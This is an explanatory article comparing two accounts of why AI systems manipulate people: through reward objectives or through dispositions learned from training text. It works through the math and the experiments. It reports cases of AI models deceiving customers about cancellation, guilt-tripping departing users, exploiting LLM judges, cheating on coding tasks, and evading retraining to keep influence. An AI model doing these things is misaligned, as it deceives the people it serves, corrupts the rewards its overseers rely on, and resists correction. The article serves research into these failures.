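# Experiments to test whether AI manipulation comes from training objectives or from model dispositions

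## What are the two accounts of where AI manipulation comes from?

An AI system manipulates a person when it influences their beliefs, preferences or choices by bypassing or exploiting their judgment, such as by deceiving them, pressuring them or using a known weakness. Companies can build systems to do this on purpose, but researchers disagree about why a system would do it when its designers never meant it to.

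On the objective-centered account, manipulation comes mainly from what training rewards. If a model scores higher whenever people's opinions or choices move in some direction, training will tend to teach it to move them that way. On the disposition-centered account, manipulation comes mainly from behavioral tendencies the model has acquired, starting with those it picked up from the human text it first learned language from. These tendencies can appear even when the final objective doesn't reward them. A developer who accepts the first account would change the reward, while one who accepts the second would worry more about the training text and the model's character.

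### A user who wants to cancel

Suppose a streaming service runs a chat assistant, and a user writes that she wants to cancel because she has hardly watched anything for two months. The assistant can tell her how to cancel. It can also use ordinary persuasion, such as truthfully mentioning a cheaper plan and leaving the choice to her. It would be manipulating her if it falsely said that an account review had to come first, or if it knew from earlier chats that she was lonely and told her how much it would miss her.

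Both have real counterparts. In a case from *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), the language model Llama-3.3-70B played the agent of a subscription service. The policy allowed the customer to cancel at once, but the agent replied that the system required a brief account review first and asked the customer to stay for one more billing cycle. The case comes from a condition labelled "instructed", so it illustrates the conduct but provides little evidence about its origin. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) analyzed 1,200 real farewells in the most-downloaded companion apps, which sell conversation with an artificial friend or partner. The apps responded to 37% of the farewells with one of six recurring tactics, including guilt appeals.

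This section follows *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in separating manipulation from related ideas. The study treats manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, the part that bypasses a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion gives her facts and reasons that she can examine. Coercion forcibly narrows her options, as the service would do by removing the cancel button. Nudging changes how the options are presented, for example by ticking "keep my plan" in advance. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. The study also separates process harm from outcome harm. If the user sees through the invented review and cancels anyway, she loses no money, but the assistant has still tried to subvert her reasoning, which is a process harm.

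Some definitions of manipulation add further conditions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the proposals along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Some authors require that the manipulator benefit. That would settle the dispute between the two accounts by definition, because an assistant that guilt-trips a departing user for no gain would no longer count as manipulating her. Requiring intent causes a similar problem. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective, and a habit copied from text might involve no such planning. The definition above therefore omits both requirements and depends only on the means used.

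### How developers train an assistant

The two accounts put the weight on different stages of training, so the order of the stages matters.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict how documents continue, using a large collection of books, articles, code and conversations. To predict dialogue well, it has to model the people speaking, including the devious ones. For instance, before any further training, the model underlying Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a story in which a woman asks an ex-colleague for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. The model wrote that he gave her a lukewarm reference.

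Midtraining is a late stage of pretraining. It uses the same prediction task, but on data the developer has selected, which can include stories in which AI systems behave well.

Supervised fine-tuning then turns the text predictor into a model that answers questions. Developers collect dialogues between a user and an assistant and train the model to reproduce the assistant's side.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies. A grader (a person, another model or a program) gives each reply a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. A reply that exploits the user's guilt can therefore become more likely because it scored well, even if nobody demonstrated that behavior beforehand.

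Character training aims to give a model stable values and traits, usually from a written constitution. Anthropic made it an explicit part of fine-tuning with Claude 3 in 2024. It uses the same techniques as the other stages but has a different purpose. According to the RLHF Book lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, developers use the constitution as an input to training, sampling principles from it as they generate data, and it does not describe how the finished model will behave. Researchers often call everything after pretraining and midtraining "post-training".

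Carroll and colleagues identified two routes to unintended manipulation. A model can imitate manipulative behavior in human data, or it can learn to manipulate because training optimizes some form of human feedback, such as approval, clicks or watch time.

### The objective-centered account

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gave the feedback route a mathematical form. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows stand for causal influence and never form a loop. Each diagram has decision nodes for what the system chooses, utility nodes for what training maximizes, and structure nodes for everything else relevant. An arrow into a decision node marks information the system has when it chooses.

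For the streaming service, the decision $D$ is the assistant's reply, one structure node $X$ is what the user believes about canceling, and the utility $U$ is 1 if she is still a subscriber next month and 0 if she is not. An instrumental control incentive on $X$ exists when, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ (every way of choosing replies that maximizes expected utility), some alternative decision $d$ gives

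$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

Here $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the system observes before it decides, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ took the value it would have had under decision $d$, while everything else went on as before. The test is whether the choice would still matter if it could affect utility only through $X$.

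Suppose, for example, that the user stays with probability 0.4 after hearing about the fictitious review and 0.1 after an honest reply. The optimal policy invents the review and gets an average reward of 0.4. If we hold that reply fixed but give the user the belief she would have had after an honest reply, the average drops to 0.1, assuming the reply works only through her belief. The two sides of the formula differ, so the objective contains an instrumental control incentive on her belief.

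Everitt and colleagues proved that one can use the graph to check whether such incentives are possible. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node, $D \to X \to U$. Here "admits" means that at least one choice of numbers for the diagram produces the incentive, so whether a particular system has it depends on the actual quantities.

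Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what she clicks, so the choice of posts can affect the reward by changing her opinions. For example, the system might get a higher click rate by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing her opinions then no longer increases the reward, but showing posts she would like still does. This works only if the predictions are based on her original opinions. If they already include the effect of earlier posts on her opinions, the system again has an incentive to change her opinions.

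The streaming service could make a similar change by scoring each reply for accuracy against its written cancellation policy. The user's belief would then have no effect on the score. This is a clean objective, meaning one under which the model gets no extra reward for influencing the person. A satisfaction rating from the user would be a poor substitute, because the assistant could raise it by flattering her. Such a rating is a manipulable reward, meaning one that a model can increase by changing the person or judge who gives it.

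The graph's inventors acknowledge that it cannot rank incentives by strength and that drawing it requires knowing the causal structure. They also acknowledge that it describes optimal policies, whereas real training yields imperfect ones. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may never act on an incentive if it had too little data or capacity, or if training settled on another strategy.

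#### Removing the incentive and keeping the influence

Designers often cannot find a clean replacement for the reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a more general method for these cases. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are one example. A path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. To calculate this reward, the designer estimates how the delicate part would have developed under some default action, then scores the real action as though the delicate part had developed that way.

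In one example, an agent must reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent pushes the person into the water. Under the path-specific objective, the agent scores the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent does take the short path, because the objective lets it respond to where the person is but gives it no reason to move them.

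In the subscription example, this would mean scoring each reply by how likely the user would be to stay if she held the beliefs a neutral reply would have left her with. The invented review would then add nothing to the score. A truthful offer of a cheaper plan would be harder to handle because it also works by changing her beliefs, so someone has to decide which beliefs the model should not be rewarded for changing. Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision and leave it to the designer.

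Farquhar and colleagues also concede that an agent with no incentive to influence the delicate state may still affect it systematically, as a side effect of pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues had excluded such side effects from their definition of the incentive. Removing the incentive therefore makes the agent safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove this.

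Their own simulation was unstable. Recommenders chose articles for ten types of users, who by construction became more interested in whatever they saw, so their preferences drifted even when the recommender chose at random. Path-specific objectives slowed this drift compared with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it.

Unlike a random recommender, a language model has many habits. If an assistant has learned from human writing that people who handle cancellations stall and plead, it may do the same even when its objective doesn't reward this. In the language of causal diagrams, that would be a side effect without an incentive. The disposition-centered account largely tries to explain where such side effects come from.

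### The disposition-centered account

The account begins with *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), which argues against the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek reward. Turner calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Training need not produce such a system, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those computations are usually about something other than reward.

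Turner's example is a system that earns reward for putting trash in a can. While it does this, it is processing information about trash, cans and how to grip things, so reward strengthens the routines for those tasks. Turner argues that even if the system later works out that a button controls the reward, it would have no reason to press it, because training never strengthened any routine aimed at reward. Selecting systems for high reward does not change this, since it selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. For example, if the goal in every training run is the only red object, training favors systems that reach red objects just as much as systems that seek the score.

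In November 2022 Turner withdrew the essay's claim that policy-gradient methods (a family of algorithms that adjust behavior directly from scores) reinforce the computations that came before the reward. According to a note on the essay, this is not true in general. The note instead says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. A later note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not use an explicit model of the environment.

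If the streaming service rewards its assistant for keeping subscribers, training can increase stalling only if the assistant already stalls sometimes. Even if the service rewards only accuracy, a habit can survive because it tends to appear in accurate replies. For example, if those replies often contain a guilty sigh about the user leaving, each reward for accuracy also strengthens the sigh a little. Turner does not discuss this case, but it follows from the point about red objects.

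Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected in the comments that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to do better by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should select for reward-seeking over time. Lukas Finnveden added that this is most plausible when reward and task differ slightly but constantly. With human feedback, a model can nearly always gain a little by working out which answer will please the human. The objection is strong in the case of manipulation, because a grader's susceptibility to flattery creates a small, constant difference of this kind. Turner disputes that the finished system would be pursuing the reward, but even if he is right, rewarding retention can make an assistant more manipulative, because the assistant only has to stumble on a tactic that works.

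Turner says that starting reinforcement learning from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way his essay has not analyzed. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) fill much of that gap. They write for Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

*The persona selection model* proposes that a pretrained model resembles an author who can write many characters, or personas. The assistant that users talk to is one of these characters, and post-training mostly refines who it is. Formally, pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over personas, and therefore a set of hypotheses about the assistant, which might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example then acts as evidence. If the example shows the assistant giving reply $y$ to input $x$, hypotheses under which the assistant would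 say $y$ become more probable and competing hypotheses become less probable. The model still has a distribution over personas after training, so the instructions and the conversation can shift which character appears.

The best-known evidence for this comes from models that researchers trained to insert security holes into code. These models also began to say they wanted to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who sabotages another person's code is more likely to be malicious, so the training raised the probability of a malicious assistant. When the users in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same replies did not have this broad effect, presumably because complying with such a request is little evidence of malice. This contrast weakens the objection that such explanations come after the fact and could have fitted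 a different result just as well, because the replies stayed the same while what they implied about the assistant's character changed. However, the experiments concern bad code and hostile statements, and they do not measure manipulation of people.

Marks and colleagues make a prediction that bears more directly on manipulation. If a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions confidential, training it to falsely deny knowing them should produce a character more willing to lie, while training it to say that it cannot share them should not. On this view, a service that trained its assistant to tell one small, convenient lie might find that it tells others when a user tries to cancel.

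*Story Imprinting* (2026) adds newer support by examining which characters in stories pass their behavior on to an assistant. Some of the characters began to talk like pirates after the person asking for help was rude. The assistant picked up this quirk more strongly from helpful characters, which resemble it, than from unhelpful ones. When a prompt told the model to be sarcastic, the pattern reversed and the model showed the sarcastic character's quirk. The effect appeared in both Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-4.1, though GPT-4.1 showed the quirks less often. Pirate talk is harmless, and guilt-tripping might not spread as easily, but the result suggests that a prompt casting an assistant as a hard-nosed retention agent could lead it to adopt such a character's behavior as well as its tone.

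Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the persona explains. At one extreme, the underlying network is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to the character it simulates. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own, which the character hides. In a middle position they describe, post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. For example, a network trained to maximize user engagement might learn to estimate whether the user is getting bored and, when she is, switch to a different personality. The system as a whole would then be trying to keep her engaged, even though no single character was. In *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that they explain everything or will still explain as much when post-training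 grows.

### What each side grants the other

The engagement example is a large concession to the objective-centered account, because in it the reward creates a drive toward influence that no character has. Turner also concedes that reward can become what a system pursues, and that some people care about reward for its own sake. Both works give the objective a role. Turner holds that rewards determine which tendencies grow, while Marks and colleagues treat post-training as evidence that can shift the assistant's character far from where pretraining left it.

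The other side concedes just as much. Farquhar and colleagues accept that influence can persist after the incentive has gone, and Everitt and colleagues never claimed that a path in a diagram predicts what a trained network will do. Carroll and colleagues, the most explicit of the three, say that an incentive is neither sufficient for manipulation, since a system may fail to act on it, nor necessary, since even a randomly initialized system could in principle behave manipulatively. They still expect a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from training incentives.

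Proponents of both accounts can accept that training reweights a model's existing inclinations, but they disagree about how much of the resulting behavior comes from the reward and how much from those inclinations. For example, an assistant that is rewarded for retaining users and stalls those who try to leave fits both accounts equally well. It may have learned to stall because stalling was rewarded, or it may have been inclined to stall already and training didn't discourage it.

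## Where do the two accounts predict different results?

Rewarding retention cannot separate the two accounts if the assistant already stalled departing users, because both predict that it will go on stalling. Rewarding an honest assistant only for accurate statements of the cancellation policy also cannot separate them, because both predict that it will stay honest.

The useful cases are mixed ones, in which a manipulative model trains under a clean objective or an honest model trains under a manipulable reward. The result depends on how far the reward can shift the model's prior, the probabilities the model gives to different behaviors before a given stage of training. This shift can be calculated exactly for one common form of reinforcement learning.

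### How far a reward can move a prior

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model departs from its starting point. If $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage and $\pi$ the model in training, the aim is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_0).$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for reply $y$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The penalty weight $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible model under this objective is

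$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. They interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The persona selection model also treats training as evidence, but about the assistant's character, whereas here the evidence bears on each reply separately. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, the solution is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic check.

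Now divide the replies into manipulative and honest ones, and suppose that every manipulative reply earns $\Delta$ more than every honest one. If we add up the probabilities in each group and divide one total by the other, $Z$ cancels. With $p_0$ as the rate of manipulation before training and $p$ as the rate afterwards,

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,\exp(\Delta/\beta).$$

A model that manipulates in 1% of its replies has prior odds of 1 to 99. If manipulation brings no reward advantage, the exponential equals 1 and the rate stays at 1%. Likewise, a model that starts at 50% stays at 50%.

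If manipulation earns one extra point and the penalty weight is 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the 1% becomes 99.6%. With a penalty weight of 1, the factor is only $e$, and the 1% becomes 2.7%. The invented review in the earlier cancellation example had an advantage of 0.3, which would raise 1% to about 17% at a penalty weight of 0.1.

The new log-odds are the prior log-odds plus $\Delta/\beta$. The two accounts can be understood as differing on which term is usually larger. Raising a 1% prior to even odds requires a $\Delta/\beta$ of 4.6, and every further tenfold drop in the prior adds 2.3 to that figure.

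This also makes the penalty weight $\beta$ hard to compare across models. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calculated that when the reward is either 0 or 1, reaching a 90% success rate requires $1/\beta$ to be about 4.4 for a model that starts at 10%, 2.2 for one that starts at 50%, and 0 for one that starts at 90%. An experimenter who gives an honest and a manipulative model the same penalty weight should therefore expect different final rates, even if the reward acts on both in the same way.

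Even with a penalty, little of the prior may survive. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that nearly all the probability goes to the best strategy once the gap between the best and second-best rewards is large enough relative to the penalty weight.

### Removing an incentive and adding a disincentive

A clean objective sets $\Delta$ to zero, which leaves the odds of manipulation unchanged. The odds fall only if the reward makes $\Delta$ negative. For example, if the reward subtracts half a point for each manipulative reply and the penalty weight is 0.1, a 50% rate falls to 0.7%. The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues only remove the incentive and don't train an agent to avoid influence.

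The distinction also matters when a developer corrects a bad reward. Suppose one stage of training raises the manipulation rate from 1% to 99.6%, and a second stage starts from that model with a clean objective. If the penalty in the second stage measures distance from that model, the solution still has a manipulation rate of 99.6%.

Real objectives can combine the two. If the streaming service scores replies for accuracy, the invented account review loses points, which discourages lying. But a truthful reply that also says how lonely the assistant will be may lose none. Both accounts predict that a punished behavior will decline, so a drop in lying wouldn't favor either one, and the guilt appeal would be the better test.

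Even a clean objective can raise manipulation if manipulative replies happen to be better in some other way. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, derived how training on correct answers changes the styles in which a model writes. The probability of a style grows in proportion to

$$1 + (e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the starting model's chance of answering correctly in that style. Suppose guilt-tripping replies state the policy correctly 90% of the time and plain ones 60% of the time. At a penalty weight of 0.1, guilt-tripping would rise from 50% to 60% of replies, although its effect on the user earned nothing. An experimenter therefore has to check that the two kinds of reply score equally well on the task itself.

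### Behaviors that training never samples

The formula describes the best possible model, and training may not find it. Suppose a model's prior probability of manipulating is one in a million, the advantage is 1 and the penalty weight is 0.05. The formula gives a final rate of 99.8%. But in a run of 100,000 samples, the chance that manipulation appears even once is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.095.$$

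So in about nine runs out of ten, there is nothing to reinforce. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) makes the general point that a success with a probability far below $1/n$ will rarely appear in $n$ samples. Turner similarly argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the theorems guaranteeing convergence to the best policy require more exploration than any real system does, since a system that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

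One lucky sample may not be enough either. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games so they could set the prior themselves. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures it is better to switch to a hammer. The researchers varied how often the training games showed this switch, then applied reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same puzzle. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts if they all fail.

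When the games showed the switch in 1 of 23 relevant decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When they showed it in 1 of 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made the switch even rarer because it kept rewarding the key. The best predictor of learning was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. A run had an even chance of learning the switch when about 35 such groups were expected. With four to eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had found before. The figure of 35 is specific to these puzzles, which do not involve manipulating people. Still, the result suggests that an honest model could stay honest through a short run with a manipulable reward but learn to manipulate in a longer one.

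Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, varied both the model's prior and the reward. They trained a model on math problems with another AI model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as just the words "Thought process:". The researchers planted 14 kinds of worthless answer in the model's earlier training data at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0%, and measured how often each judge accepted each kind. In all 12 of the main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, the first kind to take hold was the one with the highest product of the two rates. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that kind in 6 runs, and the model's own tendency alone did so in 2. Without planting, the worthless answers were so rare that none took hold in 300 training steps.

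These tricks were used on an automated judge, and persuading a person may work differently. But the experiment shows why it can be misleading to ask whether the prior or the reward matters when their effects multiply. It also suggests that the balance can change during training. In some runs, a second trick later overtook the first, and in every such case the judge accepted the second trick more often. The model's starting habits helped determine which trick became established first, and the reward then favored a higher-reward trick that the model was still producing.

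### Where real training departs from the formula

Some developers leave out the penalty. Korbak and colleagues explain that the best model then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring replies, and the prior matters only for breaking ties. Even then, the 50% prior from the worked example may not stay at 50%.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed training without the penalty and found that the ratio between two outcomes $i$ and $j$ changes as

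$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j,$$

where $a$ is the amount by which an outcome's reward exceeds the current average. Suppose 45% of replies are manipulative, 35% are honest and 20% are useless, and that only the useless ones earn nothing. The manipulative and honest replies have the same positive $a$, but the manipulative ones are more common, so they pull ahead. The drift slows as the useless replies disappear, and there would be none if every reply scored the same. A penalty opposes this drift. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that it pulls the log-odds back toward their starting value, so training can settle at a point between the extremes.

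The formula also assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities. Dymetman tested what happens when it can't, using a toy model that could look back only one digit. The model wrote three-digit strings and earned a reward when the first and last digits matched. Nine strings earned the full reward, but with a penalty weight of 0.1 the model put 97% of its probability on 000. A model might likewise favor a stock guilt appeal over an equally rewarded honest explanation only because the appeal is easier to learn.

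Finally, the formula treats every prompt separately, but in real training, what a model learns on some prompts changes its behavior on others. In one of the puzzle runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. This matters for the disposition-centered account, which predicts that training on one task will change how a model behaves on others.

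Training details can also change how quickly a behavior spreads. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks. A higher initial rate of cheating did not always mean that cheating took over sooner. For the same starting model, changing the order of the problems, the number of attempts or the learning rate greatly changed when cheating took over. Researchers who stop a manipulation experiment after a fixed number of steps could therefore conclude that a model's disposition makes it resistant to learning manipulation, when the training setup only slowed the learning.

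### Predictions for four contrasts

Each account has a strong and a moderate version. If the strong objective-centered version is right, enough training leads a model to whatever behavior scores best, regardless of its starting tendencies. If the strong disposition-centered version is right, a model's acquired character determines how it treats people, and later rewards hardly change that.

The moderate versions of both accounts share the view in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that training selects among patterns of computation according to the behavior they produce. The patterns a model ends up with depend on this selection and on a prior over them. The moderate objective-centered version predicts that selection will dominate when a behavior earns clearly more reward and appears often enough. The moderate disposition-centered version predicts that the prior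 will matter more, because many patterns earn about the same reward and some that would earn high reward never appear.

| Contrast | Strong objective-centered | Moderate objective-centered | Moderate disposition-centered | Strong disposition-centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean objective, manipulative prior | Manipulation fades almost to nothing | It stays near its starting rate or drifts down | It stays near its starting rate, and can rise if it accompanies good answers | It stays at its starting rate, on trained and untrained tasks |
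| Manipulable reward, strong character training | Manipulation takes over, and character only delays it | It takes over if it pays enough and appears often enough | It rises slowly, mostly in forms that fit the character, such as flattery | It stays rare even after it has earned rewards |
| More reinforcement-learning compute | Models with different priors become alike | They become alike where one behavior clearly pays better | They become alike on trained tasks but not elsewhere | They stay different |
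| New opportunity for influence | The model uses it when it expects a reward | The model uses it if it resembles tactics that earned rewards | Models with equal training scores use it differently | The model uses it as its character would |

#### Clean objective, manipulative prior

The strong objective-centered account predicts that unrewarded manipulation will disappear, but the odds formula gives no reason for this. The prediction also requires manipulation to have some disadvantage, such as taking up space that a better answer could have used. If the experimenter has ruled out such disadvantages and manipulation still persists through long training, that would count against the strong version. A steady rise in manipulation would count against the moderate version too, provided manipulative replies were no better in other respects.

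It would count against the disposition account if manipulation quickly vanished on both trained and untrained tasks, although nothing had penalized it. Either account could explain a partial decline. Proponents of the training-objective account would attribute it to the missing incentive, while proponents of the disposition account would suspect that honest replies scored slightly better or that the training examples had changed the assistant's character.

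#### Manipulable reward, strong character training

If a model with strong character training stays honest under a reward it could raise through manipulation, the result supports the disposition-centered account only if the model tried manipulation during training. If it never did, the reward had nothing to reinforce, and the result fits both accounts. The experimenter therefore has to count how often manipulation appeared and how often it was rewarded.

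In the study of AI judges, each trick was rewarded in 234 to 804 responses before it became common. If a model's manipulative replies received a clear advantage hundreds of times without becoming more common, that would be hard to explain with the objective-centered account, unless the penalty was large. The disposition-centered account would have trouble explaining a model that passed every test of character, then began manipulating nearly everyone after a short period of reward.

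#### More reinforcement-learning compute

More compute brings a model closer to the odds formula's solution and gives rare behaviors more chances to appear. Compute is not a term in the formula itself, so how similar two models become depends on the reward. With an advantage of 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, models with priors of 1% and 50% end up at 99.6% and almost 100%. With no advantage, they stay 49 percentage points apart however long training lasts.

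Modest evidence suggests that such training can make starting differences matter less. Oh and colleagues trained a model on math problems, then prompted it to play different personas while solving harder ones. Before this training, its accuracy with the worst persona was 62% of its accuracy with the best, and afterwards it was 68%. These results are only weak evidence of how the personas would treat a user, because they measure mathematical accuracy.

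If manipulation rises with compute in a single model under a manipulable reward, both accounts can explain it. Comparing several models is more informative. Suppose models with different priors still differed just as much in how often they manipulated after a hundredfold increase in compute, even though all of them had often tried manipulation and been rewarded for it. That would count against the objective-centered account. The disposition-centered account would be undermined if the models converged on every task and then all changed their behavior when the experimenter reversed the reward.

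#### New opportunities for influence

Suppose the streaming service gives its trained assistant access to users' old conversations, which it never had in training. The assistant could now find out who is lonely, but it has never been rewarded for using that information.

A model's training scores may not reveal what it will do in deployment. According to *The behavioral selection model*, a model that seeks reward, one that performs well to gain influence for a later goal, and one with a patchwork of narrow habits can all do equally well in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

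Experimenters can separate these motives by credibly offering the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, but a model that wants to keep its influence after training should decline, because accepting would prompt developers to retrain it.

If models with the same reward history but different pretraining or character training used the old conversations in consistently different ways, that would count against the objective-centered account. The evidence would count against the disposition-centered account if models with very different characters all exploited lonely users when told that the grader counted retained subscribers, and all stopped when told that it counted only accuracy.

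If an assistant had already earned rewards for guilt-tripping users, both accounts could explain why it searched the old conversations for weaknesses. On the training-objective account, it had learned to pursue retention and had found a new way to do so. On the disposition account, the rewards had made its character more manipulative, much as training on insecure code made other models more hostile.

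## How can an experiment measure manipulation?

A model can rank first on one test of persuasion and last on another. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) adapted nine published tests and ran them on the same fifteen language models. In some tests, the models had to argue honestly, for example to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In others, they had to manipulate, for example to con a simulated person into donating money. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests that gave consistent scores, the average correlation between rankings was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

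Part of the disagreement came from refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refused task as zero, the same as a failed attempt, which lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. The scores therefore mix a model's ability to persuade with its willingness to try. If character training taught an assistant to refuse openly manipulative requests, its score would fall on any test that includes such requests, even if it guilt-tripped users who are leaving as often as before.

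### Propensity and efficacy

Akbulut and colleagues separately measured propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy, which is how much those tactics change what people believe or do. They ran nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India.

In the policy experiments, participants first rated their support for a proposal from 0 to 100. One group then chatted with a model that had a covert goal, such as winning their support, and was told to use specific manipulative tactics. A second group chatted with a model that also had a covert goal but was told not to deceive them or invent misinformation. A third group read one-sided arguments on cards instead of chatting with a model. Everyone then rated the proposal again and decided whether to sign a petition and whether to donate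 part of their bonus to a campaign group.

To measure propensity, a judge model checked each reply in the policy conversations for eight cues. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their own perception, and making people doubt the sources around them. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal.

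The 8.8% shows that a model can use such tactics without instructions to do so, but the model still had a reason to change the participant's mind. In simulated conversations, Akbulut and colleagues added a condition in which the model only had to help the participant decide. Cues appeared in 1.9% of those replies, compared with 22.3% when the model had a covert goal and 64.5% when it also had instructions to manipulate. A covert goal alone raised the rate about twelvefold. Because that goal came from a prompt and not from training, the increase is not clear evidence for the objective-centered account. The prompt may have brought out a character that the model had learned from human text, as the disposition-centered account would predict.

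Using more cues did not reliably change more minds. Among participants who initially opposed the model's position on a policy, about 49% switched sides after talking to the model instructed to manipulate, and 46% after talking to the model given only a goal. The difference was not statistically significant. With the cards, 31% switched. Across the three domains, the instructions made a significant difference to only 3 of 12 outcomes. The largest difference was in health, where 55% of participants switched their preferred supplement with the instructions and 41% without them. The judge counted cues only in the policy conversations, so there is no cue rate to compare with the health result.

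Participants were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations. A model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, which would make the tactic look ineffective.

A smaller study suggests the opposite. *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) showed 120 people neutral replies and manipulative ones of three strengths. The stronger the manipulation, the higher people scored on an index that combined compliance, trust and emotional reaction. But the paper reports the correlation as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another, so its result deserves less weight than that of the much larger study.

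Efficacy also helps predict what training will do, because a manipulable reward favors a tactic only if it works on whoever gives the reward. If guilt appeals rarely change people's minds, an assistant rewarded for changing minds may learn to use fewer of them, as the objective-centered account would predict. An experimenter who counted only guilt appeals could mistake this decline for evidence that the model's character had kept the reward from making it manipulative.

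### Cheaper measures and their errors

Experiments with thousands of people are expensive, and some topics are too dangerous to test on anyone. Researchers therefore often replace the participant, the rater or both with a model.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, counted attempts to persuade, whether or not they succeeded. They instructed a model to persuade a simulated user of a statement, and a judge model classified each message as an attempt or not. GPT-4o tried to persuade users of 59 of 100 clearly harmful statements, such as ones encouraging violence, although it refused every request for direct help with the same acts. The judge agreed with human raters 84% of the time about whether a message was an attempt. It could not grade the strength of an attempt, and on a 100-point scale it tended to return scores such as 85.

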